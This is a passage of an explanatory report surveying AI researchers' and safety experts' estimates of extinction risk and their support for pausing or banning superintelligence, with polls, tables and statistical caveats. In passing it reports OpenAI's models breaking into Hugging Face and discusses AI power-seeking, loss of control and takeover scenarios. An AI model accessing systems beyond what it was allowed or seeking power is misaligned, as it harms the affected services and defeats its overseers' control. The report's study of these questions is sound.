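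In the best-known survey question, AI Impacts asked 1,321 people how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how probable respondents thought extinction alone was. They also don't establish which policy respondents would favor, because people who agree on the risk can still disagree about whether to halt, as Scher and colleagues do with Bostrom.

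Many respondents expected AI to go well but also accepted that it might go catastrophically wrong. AI Impacts asked how high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out for humanity in the long run. It defined HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, because a machine could meet it by outperforming humans only slightly. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Campaigners for a ban would therefore have to win over many people who are optimistic about AI despite accepting this risk.

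Many respondents doubted that AI systems would seek power, which is a step in the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. AI Impacts asked about 650 of them how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was an even chance or higher for every trait except taking actions to attain power. Researchers who expect such behaviour usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the argument that computing hardware and freedom from interference help a system with nearly any goal. Those who don't know this argument or reject it have one less reason to want a ban, though other reasons remain, such as the chance that terrorists use AI to engineer a virus.

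### How the wording changed the answers

Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the extinction question and gave each respondent one. Nearly everyone also answered the broader question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), dividing 100% probability among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
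|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI, assuming it exists, has an extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Respondents who were asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI in general gave 5%. These medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But the two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them give 10% or more. That share was 51% in the loss-of-control group and 47% in the other, and chance alone could produce such a gap between random groups of this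 size.

The format of the question made more difference. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, the mean for the worst one was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the stand-alone question. The five-outcome question told respondents to assume that HLMI exists, which should, if anything, have raised the figure. Perhaps they gave less to extinction because they had to leave room for four other outcomes. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that the central finding, a median of at least 5%, holds across all four wordings. That is true of the median, but a journalist quoting the mean could report either 9% or 16.2%.

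Answers about timing changed even more with the wording of the question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by 2047. When AI Impacts asked other respondents the same question about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they are 69 years apart. Asking for the probability of HLMI by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, doubled the expected wait from 17 years to 34.

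A poll about banning superintelligence would probably be just as sensitive to its definitions. Hardin's press release for the 2025 statement defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, while the statement's preamble said essentially all cognitive tasks. Researchers put full automation seven decades later when a question mentions jobs instead of tasks, so they might well support a ban under one of those definitions and reject it under the other.

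In 2022 another team asked authors at computational linguistics conferences for a yes-or-no answer, rather than a probability, on whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, out of a target population of 6,323, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could answer either way, depending on whether they consider a 5% chance plausible. These researchers could therefore look dismissive and AI Impacts' respondents look alarmed, although many in both groups may have held the same view.

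### Dietterich's objection and the checks for bias

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

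The built-in assumption cannot explain the highest estimates. It was part of the question about the long-run effect of HLMI, which produced the lowest estimates, but not of the three direct questions about extinction. Dietterich's doubt that the answers reflect careful analysis is harder to dismiss. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so most of the estimates are probably quick impressions. But respondents who had thought about it more gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, or they may have given it more thought because they were already worried.

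Other critics suspect that the people who answered AI Impacts' survey don't represent the field. Several of the organization's funders support effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction from AI seriously. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation and guessed that people who get less email, mostly junior researchers, were more likely to reply.

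Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They described the survey only vaguely in the invitations, so that people with strong opinions about extinction would not be especially likely or unlikely to open it. They also offered everyone $50, after a trial in which people offered the money responded at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished, and over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so few respondents can have quit when extinction came up. Most groups responded at similar rates. Seniority had little effect on the estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so even if Mitchell is right about junior researchers, their numbers would not have changed the result much.

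These checks can detect bias linked to visible traits, such as seniority or publication venue, but not a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents who share those traits, because nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond think. If half the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, they make up about 7.5% of the people AI Impacts reached. The share of everyone reached who hold that view could in theory be anywhere from 7.5%, if all the non-respondents disagree, to 92.5%, if they all agree. Neither extreme is believable, and the checks make a large error less likely, but only answers from the non-respondents could rule it out.

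### The round of December 2024

The newest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from a survey conducted in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

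On the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median doubled from 5% to 10%. As with the effect of wording, the doubling exaggerates the change; the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents now gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023 across the same versions. That shift of four or five percentage points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Perhaps more strikingly, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%.

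The respondents also expected HLMI sooner, with a 50% chance by 2042 instead of 2047. Supporters of a ban could cite both changes, but AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. Those people have seen the most capable systems but also earn their living from them, so it is unclear which way their underrepresentation skews the results. The answers were also well over a year old when they were published.

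### The preferred pace of progress

In one question closer to policy, AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the following five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred pace | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than now | 35% | 34% |
| Of these, much slower | 5% | 9% |
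| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster than now | about 39% | 34% |

In 2023 slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than wanted slower progress, and by the end of 2024 the two groups were equal. Neither had a majority. The share who wanted slower progress did not grow as estimates of extinction risk rose, though some in this group seem to have come to want a larger slowdown, since support for much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. Part of the fall in the share who wanted faster progress may be due to a difference in how the percentages were calculated. The 2024 figures add up to 97%, whereas in 2023 Grace and colleagues excluded the few people who answered "other" before calculating percentages.

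These answers can't show how many of the 34%, or of the other two thirds, would support a ban, because the question offered no option to stop and did not mention superintelligence or the law. Someone who wanted AI to advance faster in medicine but never to reach superintelligence might have chosen "somewhat faster". The 2025 statement's organisers similarly described its signatories as people who want controllable tools rather than slower AI development. Conversely, a researcher could ask for much slower progress to give humanity a better chance of building superintelligence safely, and might therefore oppose a permanent ban.

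The instruction about all projects also matters because it removed the fear that careful developers would fall behind careless ones, which is one of the most common arguments against slowing down. A researcher who thinks a slower pace would be ideal but expects China to ignore any agreement could still tick "slower". If AI Impacts had asked about a slowdown by one country alone, the figure would probably have been lower.

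The researchers agreed much more about safety research. In December 2024, 72% wanted society to prioritize it more or much more, compared with 70% in 2023 and 49% in 2016. AI Impacts defined it as research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems, so it includes alignment and control but also work on problems such as bias. This is the clearest majority support for anything resembling one of the five strategies. It is not evidence against a ban, because most people who want to prohibit superintelligence also want more safety research.

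### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to AI Impacts asking researchers for a probability of extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that this treats researchers as forecasters and leaves them no room to describe the risk in their own terms. For their own survey, they listed people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open for a month in the summer of 2024, and respondents were not paid. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 completed responses, about 4% of the people invited.

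One open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew answers from 3,718 people. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the category for answers about human extinction or AI taking over, had 3.4%. Karanam, a member of the team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that extinction is not what worries the field.

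The 3.4% for existential risk depends on how the coders divided the answers. They made separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. This is an upper limit, because the same answer can appear in more than one category and some of these respondents surely had milder problems in mind. Karanam also notes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about alignment or control.

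Even the lowest figure does not contradict AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. When AI Impacts asked in December 2024 how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, misinformation came first, with 83% calling for substantial or extreme concern. But 46% and 43% said the same of its two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Researchers who rank extinction low on a list of worries are unlikely to campaign for a ban on superintelligence and would seldom make it their first choice of policy, but they could still accept one.

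The London team also asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 51% of the sample, were much more likely to agree than the rest. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), though the people who worry about these are not necessarily the ones who want fast development. These results give little support to some campaigners' hope that researchers will turn against superintelligence once they see that it is possible, although a correlation cannot show what would happen if someone changed their mind.

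Disagreement with "as quickly as possible" would be poor evidence of support for a ban in any case, because someone who would delay each new model by a month gives the same answer as someone who would outlaw AI development. In the sample, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. These researchers would reject a general ban on AI. They were not asked about a ban on superintelligence that left existing products alone, so they might support one.

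### Priorities, regulation and automated research

The AAAI also surveyed AI researchers about AGI, and 475 of its members responded. O'Donovan and colleagues quote its finding that 77% chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit as the priority, while 23% chose pursuing AGI directly. They also quote its finding that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

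The 77% figure shows that most of these researchers do not share the leading companies' stated ambition, but people can give a goal lower priority without wanting to ban it. The wording also favours the majority answer, as few engineers would say they prefer an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. Even an employee of an AI company might have chosen it, believing that the company's route to AGI strikes an acceptable balance. The researchers' doubts about scaling probably weaken the demand for a ban, since people who do not expect current methods to produce AGI have less reason to hurry.

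The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts and found that, like the public, they wanted more regulation, despite being far more hopeful about AI. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. "More regulation" is easy to accept because it covers everything from labels on synthetic images to a prohibition. Still, the finding suggests that most of these experts don't object in principle to legal limits on AI, and anyone proposing a ban would need that acceptance.

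*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. If AI systems did the research that improves AI, progress might become too fast for anyone to check. Seventeen expected the most capable research systems to stay inside companies or governments, out of public view. The researchers suggested different remedies, however, and some explained why a particular remedy might do more harm than the problem. The academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that explosive growth would happen.

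Twenty of the 25 interviewees agreed that automated AI research posed a grave risk, which is a large majority, although so few selected interviewees cannot represent the field. Automated AI research is a specific activity that governments could restrict without defining superintelligence, and the lack of a definition was Ball's main difficulty with the 2025 statement. If experts ever agree on a prohibition, it may be more likely to cover automated AI research than superintelligence itself. The interviews support that idea only weakly, because the 20 agreed that the risk was grave, not that governments should forbid the work.

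### Margins of error and selection effects

In a more recent survey of AI researchers, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable AI systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That is far more than the 34% who preferred slower progress in December 2024. Opinion may have shifted since then, for example after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the surveys also used different questions and had different respondents. The majority also combines people who wanted to slow development with people who wanted to stop it. Those who wanted to slow it may oppose stopping, and even supporters of a temporary stop may oppose a ban that could last for decades.

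Small polls of this type usually come with a margin of error, which many readers take for a measure of how far the poll can be wrong. Suppose that 103 researchers answer, and that 39.2% of them want development to slow down. With *p* as that share and *n* as the number of answers, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.392 × 0.608 / 103) ≈ 0.094,

or 9.4 percentage points either way. The interval runs from 29.8% to 48.6%. If a pollster drew many random samples of 103 from the same population and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. So even a perfectly conducted poll of this size could not tell the pollster whether support for a slowdown was closer to a third or to a half.

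The formula covers only random sampling error. It assumes that every researcher was equally likely to end up among the 103, which is false if people with strong opinions answer more often. If researchers who want a slowdown are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, true support of only 24% would produce the poll's 39.2%, because 2 × 0.24 divided by (2 × 0.24 + 0.76) is about 0.39. If opponents are twice as likely to reply, true support is about 56%, a majority. Both values lie outside the interval.

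A larger sample would not correct this error. With 10,300 respondents instead of 103, the margin of error would shrink to less than one point, but supporters would still reply twice as often, and the poll would still show about 39% support when the true figure was 24%. A pollster can reduce the error only by getting answers from people who are reluctant to reply, as AI Impacts tried to do by offering $50, or by finding out how they differ from those who replied.

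A self-selected group, such as an audience at Harvard, can give very different estimates from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers, collected before the event, to a version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023, and their mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2%. Selection was probably not the only cause of the difference. The organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development and offered bands instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers replied.

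## Surveys and statements of people who work on extinction risk

The people who study extinction risk from AI for a living are probably the experts most likely to agree on a ban, because they know the arguments better than most machine-learning researchers do and, on average, rate the danger higher. Polls find that many of them want AI development to slow down or pause. Pollsters have rarely asked them whether governments should prohibit superintelligence, so their views on that are less clear.

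### The Summit on Existential Security

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people who were about to attend, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. AI Impacts' latest median for AI researchers in general was 10%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Summit question did not name AI as the cause, and one respondent had mostly nuclear war in mind.

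The Summit question also combined extinction with disempowerment, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment means. One did not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today had gone. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The difference can be large. A researcher who discussed the results online put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these give

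0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9% for extinction. A campaigner who quoted the 35% as a chance of extinction would overstate this researcher's view about fourfold.

The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into reducing various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They did not ask about a ban. The highest average, +0.78, went to the danger of people using AI to seize lasting power, for example in a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on this. Takeover by an AI system with the wrong goals, the danger that most supporters of a ban have in mind, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI after 2032 accounted for almost all of that negative score, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work.

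Respondents could also pick up to three sub-fields, out of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. Because the question was about additional resources, a respondent who thought technical research vital but already well funded would have left it out, so the low ranking does not show that the field has given up on alignment and turned to the law. Those who chose advocacy may also have wanted to advocate different things, from transparency rules to a prohibition.

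One respondent wanted a slowdown, pause or moratorium listed as its own category and would have rated it "much more", because the alternatives seemed so fragile that even a very difficult policy was worth attempting. Nobody knows how many of the other 58 would have agreed. Their worry about people seizing power doesn't show this either, because that worry, like Ball's, can be a reason for or against a ban.

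In their memos for the event, attendees disagreed about questions that bear more directly on a ban. Some thought alignment was solvable and that researchers had already dealt with much of the worrying behaviour in current models. Others thought current models were seriously misaligned and that the same faults would be deadly in more capable ones. Attendees also disagreed about whether having AI systems do alignment research is a plan or merely a hope. Someone who is optimistic on both questions has much less reason to want a ban.

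Critics of the survey objected to how its participants were chosen. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, told them to read memos promoting those ideas, polled them, and presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. This critic guessed that people who share those ideas do about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers defended the memos better than the invitations. They accepted that an event on existential risk selects for certain beliefs, but said that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos got attention, that many people had probably answered before reading any, and that the answers showed a wide range of views.

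Another critic listed five groups with a different outlook, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and the people around Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the five had been decently represented. More guests from MIRI and the pause campaigns would have raised support for a ban, while more from Anthropic's circle, which the critic described as more favourable to racing, would probably have lowered it.

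### Polls about pausing

For an older survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, an organisation that works on neglected approaches to alignment. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a version that also covers a second survey. Most also doubted that current research would solve alignment before somebody builds AGI.

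The 60% is hard to use because the "or" in the statement means it includes both supporters of a pause and supporters of a slowdown. When a reader pointed this out, Berg conceded that the question did not separate the two groups and said the team had only wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. In a comment on *Our current big stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI read more into the result, taking it to mean that most alignment researchers support pausing AI development so that alignment research can catch up.

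The sample has weaknesses. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk, and promised a $40 donation for each eligible respondent. Most respondents were under 30, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The answers date from early 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

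Some people in the field thought that calling for a pause did harm. Participants interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reached no consensus on what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, but advocating an unhelpful pause was one of the more common answers. Part of the disagreement was about timing. Scott Alexander recalls in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that in 2023 some people wanted to save a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, when even six months would be valuable. He thinks that time has now come, and that governments and companies need to start coordinating early because an agreement will take so long to reach.

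Two small online polls offered a wider choice. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, which ran on LessWrong in August 2025, the organiser posted each policy as a separate comment and asked readers to vote for or against it. About 30 people voted. The policy with the most support was pausing AI now if every country does so. Voters also strongly supported making progress very slow, pausing after a major disaster, and pausing once AI greatly speeds up its own development. Shutting AI down for decades got only moderate support, and a pause by one country alone got almost none. Voters strongly opposed never building AGI.

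The organiser noticed that people seemed to be voting for anything they thought good, even if it would not be enough, so the poll measures what people find acceptable. A similar poll of EA Forum users came closer to measuring first choices, since each of its 39 voters seems to have picked a single position.

| Position | Share of 39 votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
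| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US laboratory | 5% |

The most popular position was "some other regulation", but 60% wanted to stop permanently, now, or when something specific happens. The median voter, ranked by strictness of position, wanted a pause after some event or threshold.

A permanent bar on AGI did poorly in both polls, but neither included the option of banning superintelligence until scientists think it safe, as the 2025 statement proposes. Someone who opposes "never build AGI" could easily support that. The LessWrong voters preferred a global pause to a unilateral one, and would probably also prefer a global ban, because rivals could overtake a country that stops alone. But there were 30 or 40 self-selected voters, so a few friends of the organiser could change the order of the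 options.

In 2026 the research group CaML began a series of polls on controversies in alignment, and put the same statements to forum readers and to a panel of 15 alignment researchers. CaML used the term "alignment researcher" loosely, since the panel included Scott Alexander, a blogger, and Jeff Sebo of New York University. The notes to the statements are mostly about research, such as whether safety benchmarks will become useless and whether a model that misbehaves in a test is only playing a role. One reader declined to answer because so many terms were undefined, and could have strongly disagreed or strongly agreed depending on what "post-AGI" or "useless" meant. CaML replied that more precise questions would be harder to answer. A poll about a ban would face the same trade-off between precision and ease of answering, and Ball's argument with Tegmark suggests that it would need to be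 quite precise.

### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark thinks the field is more divided than such polls suggest. Soon after the launch of the 2025 statement, he wrote that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. The first camp wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so it is better for their own company or country to build it first. The second camp says that nobody should race, because people could not control superintelligence or because it would lead to tyranny, disempowerment or extinction.

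Tegmark says that both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction but split over the 2025 statement. He had personally offered the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies the chance to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. This is stronger evidence than their absence from the publicised names, because it shows that they were asked. He also says that the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while the second wants binding safety standards like those for medicines, under which a company may not sell a product until independent experts approve it.

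Tegmark's division into two camps works well for company leaders, who have to decide whether to build superintelligence, but it is too simple for others. The 21% of EA Forum voters who would pause after a particular event want neither to race nor to stop now, and the 31% who prefer other regulation could belong to either camp. Many of the LessWrong voters who supported a global pause also thought it acceptable to take a safety job at a leading AI company, which is consistent if they expect the race to continue regardless of what they want. Tegmark's first camp combines a forecast that superintelligence is coming with a plan to build it first, and a researcher can accept the forecast without liking the plan.

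When an EA Forum user claimed that most of the effective altruism movement belonged to the first camp, the person who ran the poll pointed to its results. The user replied that the poll had missed the people with money and influence, since no major donor had answered and nobody represented the largest funder. Both may be right, because members can want a pause while donors fund something else.

Tegmark acknowledges that a person's employer doesn't fully predict which camp they are in. Someone at one of the top companies told him they would sign the 2025 statement if they weren't afraid it would hurt their career.

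### Private support and public statements

Some people in the field therefore argue that safety researchers at AI companies should say openly that they would rather everyone stopped. A researcher may take a job at a company to make superintelligence safer, believing that somebody will build it anyway, while still preferring that nobody build it. If such researchers talk only about their technical work, politicians may conclude that they are content with the race. One supporter of speaking out had heard this from several elected officials. A sceptic doubted that a few employees would make any difference when Hinton already says such things and the chief executives do not. The sceptic would also have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees spoke out. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees signed a letter, but it called for tools to slow automated AI development, which is a smaller demand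 than stopping.

One researcher answered the challenge by writing that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that coordinating not to would be better. But not everyone who stays silent privately supports a ban. An OpenAI employee who joined the discussion called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought there was only a tiny chance that it would kill or disempower everyone in the next few decades, and would not support a ban or a pause.

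In 2025 a group of campaigners privately circulated a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence among people who had done technical research on AI safety, mostly outside the leading companies. They wanted to make hidden support for a ban common knowledge, as the 2023 statement had aimed to do for concern about the risk. One of them had heard from a policymaker that the 2023 statement was ambiguous, because a reader could take it to mean only that experts wanted more money for their own research.

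Some researchers refused to sign even though they agreed with the view. The campaigners published the reasons along with their replies.

| Reason for not signing | Campaigners' reply |
|---|---|
| I would not support a permanent ban | Any law can be repealed, and this ban need only be as hard to overturn as the one on human cloning |
| The statement does not say how the ban would end | A ban ends when scientists and the public come to agree that it should |
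| Superintelligence is too tempting for states to give up | States have held back from other tempting technologies, such as cloning |
| I would word it differently | Nearly everyone would, and you can publish your own version too |
| Policy is outside my expertise | Policymakers need clear signals from experts |
| We should save our political capital until a catastrophe | People act well after a catastrophe only if somebody has prepared the ground |

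A researcher who dislikes the wording, or who wants to save political capital, may well accept a ban. Someone who thinks that states would never keep to a ban, or that it would outlast its purpose, is less likely to. The campaigners admit that a ban could last too long, but one of them thinks that only a very long delay to superintelligence would do more harm than even a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. Bostrom, in whose models a delay of a few years is usually best, would weigh the two very differently.

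Some readers thought the campaigners should first have asked researchers what they would be willing to sign, and then written a sentence to fit, as scientific bodies do with their position statements and as the organisers of the 2023 statement probably did. The campaigners answered that a short text must leave out nearly everyone's favourite point, and that each change means going back to everyone who has already signed. One reader suggested asking for "some form of global ban or pause", which people who want either could sign. That wording would probably attract more names, but like AE Studio's question, it would not show which of the two the signatories wanted.

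The campaigners did not publish how many people had agreed, refused or ignored them, so their list of reasons shows that hidden support exists but not how much. Conditional pledges could help measure it. Tegmark invited company employees to promise to sign if a given number of colleagues did the same, and the campaigners made a similar suggestion. Suppose 60 researchers at one company support a ban, but each would sign only if at least 20 colleagues did. An ordinary open letter would get no signatures, because nobody would go first. If all 60 sent their conditions to a trusted organiser, the organiser could publish their names together.

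When AE Studio asked alignment researchers to predict their colleagues' answers, they wrongly expected most to think AGI was less than five years away. They also overestimated their colleagues' pessimism about making significant progress on alignment. So researchers' hidden opinions do not always favour a ban, and some researchers might see less need for one if they learned that their colleagues were more hopeful about alignment than they had thought.

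### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 several researchers at leading AI companies spoke out. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Two days later Forlini (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views, and complained that he had not said what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little harsh, since Coxon urged other researchers to call for different conditions. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* also quotes him as writing that preventing a global race may require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban would stop work on any stronger model, however far it was from superintelligence, so it is closer to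 a pause than to the prohibition in the 2025 statement. Coxon said it might be necessary but did not demand it.

The reply that attracted most attention came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger agreed with Coxon that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His figure covers only extinction within ten years, while the Summit's 25% includes disempowerment and runs to the end of the century, so his is more alarming than it looks beside theirs. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* reported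 that in a follow-up he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

Everything in Hubinger's replies could support an argument for a ban, but he did not call for one there. He thought Anthropic was doing its best. Other senior researchers who spoke during the same days also gave warnings that were stronger than their demands.

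| Researcher | The danger | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon, formerly Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Colleagues to demand different conditions; perhaps a temporary ban on improving models |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | No policy in his widely quoted replies |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years | No policy in his widely quoted posts |
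| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | Permanent loss of control if alignment does not improve first; most people could die | Stronger safety oversight at all leading companies |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Racing towards self-improving AI is risky | Voluntary slowing, and binding rules on pace for all companies |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest to asking for a law, but he wanted it to set a slower pace. According to Nolan, he also expects more powerful models to help make later ones safe. A ban would stop companies from building such models beyond a certain point. Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote when explaining why he had just joined the board that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reported. He probably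 would not have taken the seat if he thought a ban was the only remedy, but he might have taken it even if he preferred a ban.

The news site Zeteo published a mocking round-up of such warnings from nine experts, including Hubinger. In its paraphrase, Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, thinks literal extinction is possible but is "heartened" by a company that is partly responsible for the danger. This does not sound like support for banning the company's main project. The round-up also included Alex Turner, who had already left Google DeepMind. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, so his resignation is not evidence that he supports a ban on superintelligence.

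The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of these messages were marketing, because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had denied this in advance, and said that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Marks likewise wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. But it would be odd for a company to market itself to investors by having its head of alignment say that it has no plan for aligning its intended product. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that the proposal for a ban that week came from a politician, Senator Bernie Sanders.

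Researchers who give equally high estimates of the danger may still prefer different policies, because the choice depends on how much each policy would reduce it. A commenter on *Our current big stupid* illustrated this with invented numbers. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if people work on alignment, and at 99% if they try to ban AI without solving alignment, would work on alignment. If alignment turned out to be much harder than expected, the two figures might become 99% and 95%. This person should then campaign for a ban, even though it would still look almost hopeless, because humanity's chance of survival would be 5% instead of 1%. Someone else who started from the same numbers might decide that alignment research was going well, lower the first figure to 10%, and carry on with that research, although 10% is about as alarming as Hubinger's estimate.

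## Alignment and control as alternatives to a ban

The risk of extinction is a weaker reason for a ban if developers can make superintelligence safe without one. The leading AI companies mostly hope to do this through alignment, with control as a safeguard in case alignment fails. Supporters of a ban think neither would work on a superintelligence, or that a competitor would build an unsafe one first.

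### The case for relying on alignment

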